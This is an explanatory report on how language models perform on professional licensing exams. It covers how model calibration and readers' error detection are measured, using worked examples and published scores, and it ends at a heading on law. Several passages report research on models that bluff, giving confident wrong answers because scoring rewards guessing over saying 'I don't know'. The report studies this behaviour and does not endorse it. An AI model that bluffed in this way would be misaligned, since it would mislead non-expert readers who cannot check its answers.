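# Language models on professional exams: accuracy, calibration and whether non-experts notice the errors

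## The exams, the models and the people who read the answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Since early 2023 at the latest, researchers have tested these models on the kind of exam questions that doctors, lawyers and accountants must answer before they can practise. The models answer many of them correctly, but their wrong answers are often worded as confidently as their right ones. This matters most to readers who cannot check the answers, such as a student revising for the exam or somebody with a legal problem and no legal training.

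### What a professional exam is

A professional exam controls entry to a profession or to a specialty within it. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, distinguish two kinds of credential that such exams lead to in the United States. A licence is permission from a government agency, and nobody may do the work without it. Certification is usually voluntary and usually marks a more advanced level of competence. An American doctor needs a state licence to practise medicine, and must pass a further exam from a specialty board before using a title such as "board-certified plastic surgeon". The distinction is not always clear, since teachers often need a certificate that is effectively a licence, and exams of both kinds count as professional exams. Margolis and colleagues cite estimates that the United States has more than 1,100 licensed occupations,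 covering about 30% of the workforce.

*Objective, consistent assessments based on practice analysis*, from the Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB), defines an exam as high-stakes when candidates must pass it to obtain a government licence. Wrong results also affect the public, because failing a competent candidate leaves one fewer practitioner and passing an incompetent one may lead to patients or clients being harmed. Margolis and colleagues also explain that governments do not leave the sorting to the market because, in technical fields, the public often cannot tell competent work from incompetent work. Members of the public face the same difficulty when they read a language model's answer to an exam question.

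Most of the questions are multiple-choice, often with a short case attached, and the candidate picks one option. Test designers introduced the format in 1915 to eliminate marking errors, and it has been the most common format in licensing and certification since the 1960s. It can test many topics in a fixed time and leaves no room for dispute over the mark. Its weakness is that candidates may recognise an answer they could not have produced, or guess correctly. With four options, blind guessing earns about a quarter of the marks.

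Some tests discourage guessing. *ChatGPT in medical school* (Friederichs, Friederichs and März, 2023) describes one, a "progress test" that 17 medical schools in Germany, Austria and Switzerland use to follow their students' knowledge. It has 200 questions, each with one best answer and a "don't know" option. The questions are at the level of the German licensing exam, but the test is not an entry exam.

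In the open-ended format, the candidate writes the answer, which may be a few lines, an essay, or a piece of work like those the job involves. Many American bar exams, for example, include a task in which candidates use a small set of supplied materials to write the kind of response a lawyer would. An examiner marks the answer against a list of criteria. This format is closer to professional practice, but the marks are less reliable. Two examiners may apply the same criteria differently, and scores on an exam with only a few long tasks depend heavily on which tasks come up.

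### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, including the question. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on huge collections of text. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) notes that these collections include textbooks, essays, forums and academic websites. Training on such text gives the answers their expert tone. After this first stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the model in post-training, partly by reinforcing responses that human raters or automatic graders score highly. Many current models also generate lengthy working before the answer, which removes some errors but not all.

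Suppose a model is about to give the letter of its answer, with probabilities of 45% for C and 40% for D. The program selects C. Nothing in the procedure requires the model to mention next that D was almost as likely. Its explanation continues a text in which the answer is C, and the most likely continuation of such a text is an argument for C.

Language models also learn fluency more easily than facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that spelling follows patterns a model can learn from examples, while some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern. For such facts, they derive a lower limit on the error rate after pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The wrong dates will still be well formed, because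 the format of a date is easy to learn. Most of what an exam covers is far better documented than a stranger's birthday, but exams also include rarely mentioned details, such as a filing deadline or an unusual drug interaction.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to write "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that the usual way of scoring models instead encourages guessing, and they compare the models to students who bluff. Under ordinary marking, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. An answer with a 30% chance of being right is then worth 0.3 points on average, and any answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same answer would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and a test-taker would do better to leave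 a blank whenever the chance of being right was below one half. Some human exams, including the Indian entrance exams JEE and NEET, carry such penalties. Tests for models mostly do not. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature. Human raters may also encourage guessing, since they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

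The model may still contain information about its own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that the probabilities of larger models match their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions. But chatbot users don't normally see those probabilities, so they can't tell how uncertain the model is unless the wording of the answer shows it.

### One wrong answer, two readers

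Here is an invented accountancy exam question. A company buys a machine for $50,000 and expects to use it for five years, then sell it for $5,000. Under the double-declining-balance method, how much depreciation does the company record in the first full year? The options are $9,000, $10,000, $18,000 and $20,000.

A model returns $18,000, with the following explanation. Spreading the cost evenly over five years would mean a rate of 20% a year, and the double-declining method doubles this to 40%. The company will get $5,000 back when it sells the machine, so it only has $45,000 to write off, and 40% of that is $18,000.

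The right answer is $20,000. The double-declining method applies its rate to the machine's full book value, which is $50,000 in the first year. The resale value matters only later, because the book value can't fall below it.

An examiner sees the mistake as soon as she reaches the $45,000. She knows that subtracting the resale value first belongs to a different method, straight-line depreciation, and she may have put $18,000 among the options because candidates confuse the two. How well the model's paragraph reads doesn't affect her judgment, because she is checking it against what she already knows.

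A learner who met straight-line depreciation last week is in a worse position to catch the error. He can confirm that the doubling of the rate and the multiplication are right, but he cannot check the subtraction, which is wrong. It looks familiar because he has just been practising it, the result is among the answer options, and the step reads exactly like the correct ones. He can otherwise judge the answer only by its tone, length and neat layout. A human tutor's manner is some guide, since people tend to slow down or trail off when a question is beyond them. Friederichs and colleagues looked for such cues in an early version of ChatGPT and found that neither the length of an answer nor the time it took was related to whether it was right.

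In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on graduate microeconomics problems and had another language model grade each explained answer separately for correctness and for coherence, meaning that the final answer follows from the reasoning shown. The $18,000 answer is incorrect but coherent, and coherence is the property the learner was able to check. Readers without the relevant knowledge can judge coherence fairly well, and may mistake it for correctness.

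Specialists who read model answers worry that non-experts will miss the errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions. All ten identified incorrect answers of some kind without prompting, and five raised the danger that plausible but false statements would mislead non-experts. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of model feedback on a mock statistics exam, distinguishes errors that students can spot easily, which are mainly a nuisance, from convincingly worded wrong explanations that teach students a false concept. These are expert judgements about what students would miss, and testing them requires an experiment with students.

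The learner could check the answer in a textbook in two minutes, but nothing in the answer gives him a reason to check this question rather than the other ninety-nine.

### Four outcomes

The model's answer is right or wrong, and the reader accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right ($20,000) | The reader ends up with the right answer | Under-reliance: the reader throws away a right answer |
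| Model is wrong ($18,000) | Over-reliance: the reader takes over the error | The reader catches the error |

A learner who rejects $18,000 still has to find the right answer among the three remaining options, and may well pick another wrong one. Catching errors is not worth much on its own, since a reader who distrusts everything catches every error but also rejects every right answer. The meaning of "accepting" an answer also depends on the setting. It can mean copying the answer onto an exam paper, rating it as trustworthy on a questionnaire, memorizing it or acting on it, and a person might do one of these but not another.

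### Three questions that need separate answers

Claims that a model "passes the bar exam" or "can't be trusted with medicine" tend to conflate how often the model is right, whether it gives a sign when it is wrong, and whether the reader notices the error. An exam score measures only how often the model is right.

Two models could each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly but differ in how they flag their errors. If one attached a warning to 15 of its 20 wrong answers and to hardly any of the right ones, while the other never attached a warning, the learner with the accountancy question would be much better off with the first, though he might not be if he skips over warnings. Noticing an error also depends on the reader. Some readers will catch an unmarked error from their own knowledge, while others will accept an answer that came with a plain caution. Even a perfect account of a model's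 warnings therefore wouldn't show how people respond to them.

The 2023 progress-test study is typical in answering only some of this report's questions. ChatGPT, then using GPT-3.5, scored 65.5%, somewhat above the roughly 60% that the German licensing exam requires. It never chose "don't know", and the authors judged that it justified wrong answers as convincingly as right ones, which is informal evidence about whether its answers show signs of doubt. No students read the answers, so the study has no data on whether they would have noticed the errors.

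Models have improved a great deal since then. AAP's press release on the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists false statements of this kind among the failures that have become less common. The remaining errors may be no easier to see, however. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models on factual questions and found no hedging word such as "might" in about three quarters of the wrong answers.

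A pass also means less for a model than for a person. Human candidates have usually completed a degree, and often a period of supervised work, before they are licensed, so the exam is one of several pieces of evidence of their competence. Exam conditions matter too. Margolis and colleagues discuss an experiment in which doctors could consult an electronic reference during a timed test, and warn that without the time limit, someone with no medical training might pass by looking things up.

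### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert is someone who could not reliably answer the exam question without help. Some non-experts are lay people, who have no training in the subject and usually want an answer so they can act on it, for example by taking a tablet or signing a lease. Others are learners, who are studying the subject. They know enough to check part of an answer, but if they accept an error, they may still believe it during the exam and afterwards.

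Whether a qualified professional counts as an expert depends on the question, not the job title. A tax accountant is a non-expert on a question about heart failure, and a dermatologist may not be much better placed to judge an obscure question in cardiology.

Learners vary just as much. Friederichs and colleagues report that first-year medical students averaged 18% on the German-language progress test and sixth-year students averaged 61%. Students near the end of the course can answer many of the easier questions unaided, so they are no longer non-experts on those questions. A finding about whether "medical students" notice a model's errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing their year of study and how hard the questions were.

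## How calibration, error detection and over-reliance are measured

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions. Its confidence is 95% on 80 of them, and it gets 70 of those right. On the other 20, its confidence is 60%, and it gets 10 right. Overall, 80 answers are right and the average confidence is 88%, so the model is somewhat overconfident. Researchers use separate measures for this overconfidence, for whether the model's confidence would help someone find the 20 errors, and for whether a reader would find them unaided. They also obtain the confidence figures in different ways.

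### Where a confidence figure comes from

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives the options. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* for four open models on the exam that Spanish doctors sit to compete for specialty training. They asked each model to reply with only the number of the right option, recorded the probability of each option number as the first token of the reply, and rescaled the four probabilities to add up to one. The highest of these probabilities is the model's confidence in its answer. For example, a model that gives 45% to option 3, 40% to option 4, 10% to option 1 and 5% to option 2 answers 3 with 45% confidence.

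That figure doesn't reflect how the other 55% is divided among the remaining options. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues used entropy instead in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (2025). They multiplied each possible token's probability by the logarithm of that probability, added up the results and reversed the sign. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, it is 1.11 for the split above but about 1.29 if A, B and D share the 55% almost equally. They also had a larger model rate the level of education each question required, and those ratings predicted errors no better than chance.

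An open-ended answer usually contains several tokens. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a common method for scoring the model's confidence in such an answer, which is to multiply the tokens' probabilities together. This gives long answers low scores, so some researchers correct for length. Each probability also depends on the working before the answer. In the accountancy example, once the model's working has reached 40% of $45,000, "$18,000" is a very likely continuation. Its high probability shows that the figure follows from the working, but is no evidence that the working is sound.

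The same answer can also be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability of the answer. The P(True) method avoids this problem. The researcher shows the model a question with the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used P(True) for short trivia answers and the probabilities of the answer options for multiple-choice questions.

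All of these count as model confidence, and all require access to the model's probabilities. Stated confidence doesn't require that access, because anyone can ask the model for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model the question and its full response, then asks for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Models use little of that scale. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly gave 90, 95 or 100.

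Researchers can also ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how it selects tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers are C, the confidence in C is 80%. This method works with any model, but asking ten times takes ten times as much computation. It also assigns 100% confidence to a wrong answer if the model repeats it all ten times.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 ways of estimating confidence, but researchers have not settled which of the main types is best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of them for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with being right, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence was the best guide to which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, these differences are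 all within the margin of error. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three earlier comparisons that each reached a different conclusion, and shows that the better signal can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model "knows when it is wrong" is hard to assess unless it specifies which kind of confidence the researchers used.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

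Nobody can check a confidence of 95% on a single question, because the answer is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

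In the example, the 80 confident answers have an accuracy of 0.875 and a confidence of 0.95, and the other 20 have an accuracy of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.60. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08.

The vertical bars remove the sign of each gap, so the ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A second model might give 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 60%, of which 35 are right. Its confidence is 10 points too high in the first group and 10 points too low in the second. The ECE is 0.10, although the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is +0.08 for the first model and zero for the second. It calls this difference the "calibration gap", a term Steyvers and colleagues use for something else.

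The result also depends on the bins. If a researcher sorted the second model's answers into two bins, above and below 50%, all 100 would be in the upper bin, the two errors would cancel out and the ECE would be zero. The effect is usually smaller in practice. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, *Rescaling confidence* found that the ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed ECE with between 5 and 25 bins for two models that answered questions in several languages. The values changed slightly, but calibration was worse outside English whatever the number of bins. Some researchers put the same number of answers in each bin, as in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), because equal-width bins at low confidence may be almost empty. A large difference in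 ECE will normally remain whichever bins are used, but a difference of 0.01 between two papers may not be meaningful.

A model that is nearly always right can also easily get a low ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence looks deceptively good in such cases. A model that answered 97 of 100 questions correctly and gave every answer 99% confidence would have an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence would be useless for finding the three wrong answers.

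The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is zero. In the example, the 70 confident right answers contribute 70 × 0.05² = 0.175, and the 10 confident errors contribute 10 × 0.95² = 9.025. The 10 less confident right answers add 10 × 0.40² = 1.6, and the 10 less confident errors add 10 × 0.60² = 3.6. The total is 14.4, or 0.144 per answer. The 10 confident errors account for more than 60% of the total.

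For comparison, a model that attached 80% to all 100 answers would score 0.16, with an ECE of zero. The model in the example has the worse ECE and the better Brier score because its confidence at least varies in the right direction. The Brier score can be split into parts that show this:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is calculated like the ECE, but with each gap squared. It is 0.0065 in the example, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and is 0.0225. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

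*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this split to 842 questions, of which models answered only 28% correctly. After recalibration, stated confidence had a low ECE of 0.03, mainly because it stayed close to that 28%, so it did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Another signal, which the paper calls behavioural consensus, had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

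Published Brier scores are not always comparable. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used a version that adds up the squared errors for all the answer options, so its maximum is 2 instead of 1. If a model puts 95% on a wrong option and the remaining 5% on the right one, the single-answer score is about 0.90 and theirs is about 1.81.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simpler meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

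AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The 80 right and 20 wrong answers in the example make 1,600 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. In 70 × 10 = 700 pairs, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one 60%. In 10 × 10 = 100 pairs these are reversed, and the remaining 800 are ties. The AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (700 + 400) ÷ 1,600, or about 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

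The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts only the pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence, so ties get no credit. Taken literally, it would give 0.44 here, which is worse than chance. The treatment of ties hardly matters for option probabilities, because two of them are almost never identical, but it would matter a great deal for stated confidence that is nearly always 90, 95 or 100.

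Lowering every confidence in the example by 8 points, to 87% and 52%, reduces the ECE from 0.08 to 0.008. The AUROC stays at 0.69 because the answers keep the same order of confidence. The model's confidence is now much closer to its accuracy on average, but it is no better at showing which answers are wrong. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medically trained model, which had a lower ECE than the general model it came from but practically the same AUROC.

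AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. If the model in the example had attached 9% and 6% instead of 95% and 60%, its AUROC would be the same, though nobody could take the percentages at face value. For this reason, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats AUROC as less useful than calibration for deciding whether to deploy a model. AUROC also becomes less reliable as models improve. If 97 of 100 answers are right, moving one of the three wrong answers in the ranking could change the AUROC by up to a third.

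### When a blank is better than an answer

Confidence is useful to a test-taker mainly for deciding what to leave out. Suppose a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong answer costs *b* points and a blank earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* points on average. It beats a blank if *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*. Adding *pb* to both sides gives *p*(*a* + *b*) > *b*, and so:

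Answer only if *p* > *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The Spanish residency exam awards three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong one, so answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above 25%. Each question has four options, so a blind guess breaks even on average.

The *p* in this rule is the real chance of being right, and a model's confidence may be a poor estimate of it. Raw confidence could not work on the Spanish exam, because the largest of four probabilities that add up to one is never below a quarter, so the model would never leave a blank. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues instead estimated *p* from each model's answers on the other seven exams in their set. They sorted those answers by confidence into ten equal groups and used the share of correct answers in the matching group as *p*. Even then, no model gained from leaving blanks, because its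 least confident answers were still right more than a quarter of the time.

Calibration matters more when the penalty for wrong answers is harsher. Suppose a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so the threshold is 90%. The model in the example answers the 80 questions on which its confidence is 95% and leaves the other 20 blank. It gains 70 points and loses 90, for a score of −20. After the 8-point reduction in confidence, every figure falls below the threshold, so the model leaves all the questions blank and scores zero. The reduction raises the score by 20 points without changing the AUROC. To score above zero, the model would need confidence that separated the 70 right answers from the 10 wrong ones, which no uniform reduction can provide.

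An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accuracy changes as the model withholds its least confident answers, and it doesn't require a fixed penalty. In the example, accuracy is 80% when the model gives all 100 answers and 87.5% when it gives only the 80 it is most confident in.

### A reader who rejects ten answers

A reader reviews the same 100 answers without seeing the model's confidence. He rejects 6 of the 20 wrong ones and 4 of the 80 right ones. His error detection rate is 6 ÷ 20 = 30%, and his false alarm rate is 4 ÷ 80 = 5%. He accepts the other 14 wrong answers, so his over-reliance is 14 ÷ 20 = 70%.

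Another reader rejects 12 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones. She detects 60% of the errors, twice as many, but her false alarm rate is about 19%. She might be better at spotting errors or just more willing to reject answers. Signal detection theory, developed for tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise, can separate these two explanations.

Its basic version assumes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Among right answers, the suspicion varies along a bell curve. Among wrong answers it follows a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards more suspicion. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the reader's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Readers reject an answer when their suspicion passes a cut-off. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and gives:

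d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

For the first reader, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.1. For the second reader, the two values are 0.25 and −0.89, so d′ is again about 1.1. A d′ of zero would mean that a reader could not tell wrong answers from right ones. These two readers distinguish them about equally well, but the second would look twice as capable if a study reported only detection rates.

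They differ in their response criterion, *c*, which is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two curves:

*c* = −½ × (z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate))

The value of *c* is about 1.1 for the first reader and 0.3 for the second. Both readers need more suspicion than the midpoint before they reject an answer, but the first needs much more than the second. The first reader's d′ is also about 1.1, which is a coincidence.

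The sign of *c* depends on what a researcher counts as a "yes". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), like this section, counts rejecting a wrong answer as a hit, so a negative *c* indicates a readiness to reject. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting right advice as a hit, so a negative *c* indicates a readiness to accept. The first reader's *c* would be −1.1 under the second convention, but his d′ would not change.

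*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an AI system that recommends a decision with one that helps people examine hypotheses. Participants reached similar overall accuracy with both, but those who got a recommendation required less evidence before they decided. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. The drawback of signal detection theory is that it assumes two equal bell curves, and a single pair of rates cannot test that assumption. A reader's doubts about a model's answers may be distributed quite differently, for instance if he checks arithmetic carefully and takes everything else on trust.

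### The same reader with a better model

The first reader rejects 10 answers, 6 of which are wrong, so 60% of his rejections are correct. He accepts 90 answers, 14 of which (about 16%) are wrong.

If both of the reader's rates stay the same and the model's accuracy rises to 97%, 60 of 2,000 answers are wrong and 1,940 are right. The reader rejects 18 of the wrong answers (30%) and 97 of the right ones (5%). He accepts 42 wrong answers and 1,843 right ones, so only about 2% of what he accepts is wrong. However, only 18 of his 115 rejections, about 16%, are correct. These results differ because the base rate, the share of the model's answers that are wrong, has fallen, while his ability to detect errors is the same.

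| Model accuracy | Wrong share of accepted answers | Justified share of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 38% | 83% |
| 80% | 16% | 60% |
| 97% | 2% | 16% |

The top row resembles many experiments, because researchers who study how people treat wrong answers choose questions that produce plenty of them. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the range of model confidence roughly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. This design is sensible for comparing how people respond to right and wrong answers. But applying the finding that "38% of accepted answers were wrong" to a model that is right 97% of the time would overstate the everyday risk almost twentyfold.

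Detection and false alarm rates generalize better across settings, though perhaps not perfectly. Readers may become more suspicious after seeing many errors and may stop checking after fifty right answers in a row. If so, a sample with more errors than usual would make readers look more vigilant than they are in ordinary use.

Whether the reader's doubts help him also depends on how often the model is wrong. With the 80% model, he makes the right decision about 82 answers in 100, rejecting 6 wrong ones and accepting 76 right ones, compared with 80 if he accepted everything. With the 97% model, he makes the right decision about 93 answers in 100 and would do better by accepting everything. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best criterion also depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. Suppose that accepting a wrong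 answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Per 100 answers from the 97% model, accepting everything then does 3 × 10 = 30 units of harm, while the reader's habits do 2.1 × 10 + 4.85, or about 26. His level of suspicion therefore makes sense for a drug dose but is probably a waste of time for a practice quiz, where accepting a wrong answer does less harm.

### Human confidence and the two gaps

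Steyvers and colleagues asked participants for the probability that the model's answer was right, rather than a verdict. Participants had read the model's explanation but were not shown the model confidence. The probability they gave is called human confidence, and the same formulas apply to it. The calibration gap is the difference between the ECE of human confidence and the ECE of model confidence for the same answers. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUROC. Steyvers and colleagues found both gaps when lay people read the models' ordinary explanations.

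Suppose the first reader puts 95% on each of the 90 answers he accepts and 40% on each of the 10 he rejects. The accepted answers are right 84% of the time and the rejected ones 40% of the time, so his ECE is 0.095 and his AUROC is 0.625. The model's values were 0.08 and 0.69, so the calibration gap is 0.015 and the discrimination gap is about 0.06. If the reader instead put 80% on every answer, his ECE would be zero, which is better than the model's, but his AUROC would be 0.5. A reader can therefore have a small or even negative calibration gap while being unable to tell which answers are wrong.

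The gaps depend on how model confidence is measured, so they could change if researchers used, for example, agreement over repeated samples instead of option probabilities. Each participant judged 40 answers, which is too few to fill the bins for an individual ECE, so Steyvers and colleagues computed ECE for whole groups.

Confidence in the model is different from confidence in oneself. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had people solve law school admission problems with ChatGPT and then rate how sure they were that their own response was correct. Someone who rejects the model's answer and trusts their own would give a high rating in that study and a low one in Steyvers and colleagues' study, where people rated their confidence in the model's answer.

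### What the reader would have answered alone

A reader who accepts 14 of a model's 20 wrong answers has an over-reliance of 70%, but he might have made some of those mistakes without the model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that the usual measure cannot separate such mistakes from the ones the advice caused. They have people answer before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

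Suppose the reader had done so and scored 40 on his own. The table shows one way the 100 questions could divide.

| Model's answer | Reader's first answer | Questions | Ends with model's answer | Keeps his own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 8 | 6 | 2 |

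Schemmer and colleagues use only the second and third rows, in which exactly one of the two is right. Where the person and the AI already agree, they argue, nobody can tell which of them the person relied on. They then compute two figures:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases in which the person was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong

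The reader's RAIR is 41 ÷ 45, or 91%, and his RSR is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Both are high. He switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one in only one case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for such switches, so by its definition his over-reliance would be 1 in 5, or 20%, instead of 70%.

Both definitions are widely used. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten judged reliance by the final decision alone and ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. The other two sorted all the combinations by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful.

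The narrower definition works less well for non-experts, because someone who seldom knows the answer will rarely be right where the model is wrong. His RSR therefore rests on a handful of questions, five in this example. RSR also leaves out the six times he switched from one wrong answer to another. Those switches did not lower his score, but a learner who had been unsure of his own answer may now believe the model's, with an explanation to support it. The 70% is more relevant to whether people notice errors, while the 20% is closer to measuring how much damage the model does compared with no model. The damage should still be weighed against the 41 questions on which the model helped.

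Two simpler measures are common and easy to misread. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final answers that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements where the person switches to the system's answer. The reader agrees with the model 90% of the time and switches in 48 of 58 disagreements, or 83%. Neither number measures whether the model was right. If the model were right 97% of the time, 90% agreement would mean that the reader was rejecting some right answers. Trust questionnaires are even worse measures, because people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, as Raees and Papangelis note.

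In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to the usual definition of over-reliance. If a reader cannot tell which answers are wrong, and the model is more accurate than he is, his best policy is to follow it every time. Under the usual definition, his over-reliance would be 100%. They instead define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and call it excessive only if it exceeds the level that a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose. They then divide any shortfall in performance into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and a loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

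In the table, the reader ends up with 80 right answers, 76 taken from the model and 4 kept against it. The model alone also scores 80. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 85, and could do so while following the model in 48 of the 58 disagreements, as the reader did. The reader therefore lost five marks because of when he followed the model, not how often. He rejected its answer four times when it was right and accepted it once when his own was right. Real readers may lack the information to reach 85, in which case the fair benchmark is lower, and estimating it takes more assumptions than computing a detection rate.

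All the measures that start from a first answer have a practical limitation, because a student who pastes a question into a chatbot usually hasn't answered it first. Someone who has already worked through the options may find it easier to notice that the model's answer is odd. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer before they saw the advice.

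## Multiple-choice exams: how often models are right

Exam scores are the usual way to estimate how many errors a model makes, and therefore how many a reader has to catch. The best published scores are now well above the pass mark in medicine, finance and software testing. Some of these scores overstate what the models know, and a few probably understate it.

### Medicine

On 1 January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's public release, Huh gave it a 79-question parasitology course exam from a Korean medical school (*Are ChatGPT's knowledge and interpretation ability comparable to those of medical students*, 2023). ChatGPT answered 48 questions correctly, or 60.8%. The 77 first-year students who had sat the exam averaged about 91%, though they had finished the course only four days earlier. Other researchers soon tried ChatGPT on the US medical licensing exam, where it came close to the pass mark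 (recounted by Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues).

The best newer models have since beaten those results. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen newer models in September 2026 on 1,273 questions drawn from the US exam. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for the highest score, 94.7%, and two DeepSeek models scored too close to them to be told apart. Human experts score 87% on these questions, GPT-4 scored 86.1% in 2023, and the pass mark is 60%. Even the weakest of the fourteen, a small Llama model from 2024, scored 67.5%.

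The same models did worse on other medical questions. On 1,000 questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams, the best score was 83.8%, below the 90% that human experts reach, so the expert-level results on the licensing questions did not extend to this set. On 303 practice cases for the later stages of the US exam, the best score was 89.1%, and every model scored at least 5.5 points lower than it had on the licensing questions.

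Scores also depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the open model GLM-5.1 earned 91.9% of the points on text questions from five years of Japanese licensing exams with reasoning on, and 85.7% with it off. A six-point difference between two studies may therefore be due entirely to this setting.

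GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the newest models, do not seem to have published scores on a medical licensing exam yet.

### Law, and the trouble with percentiles

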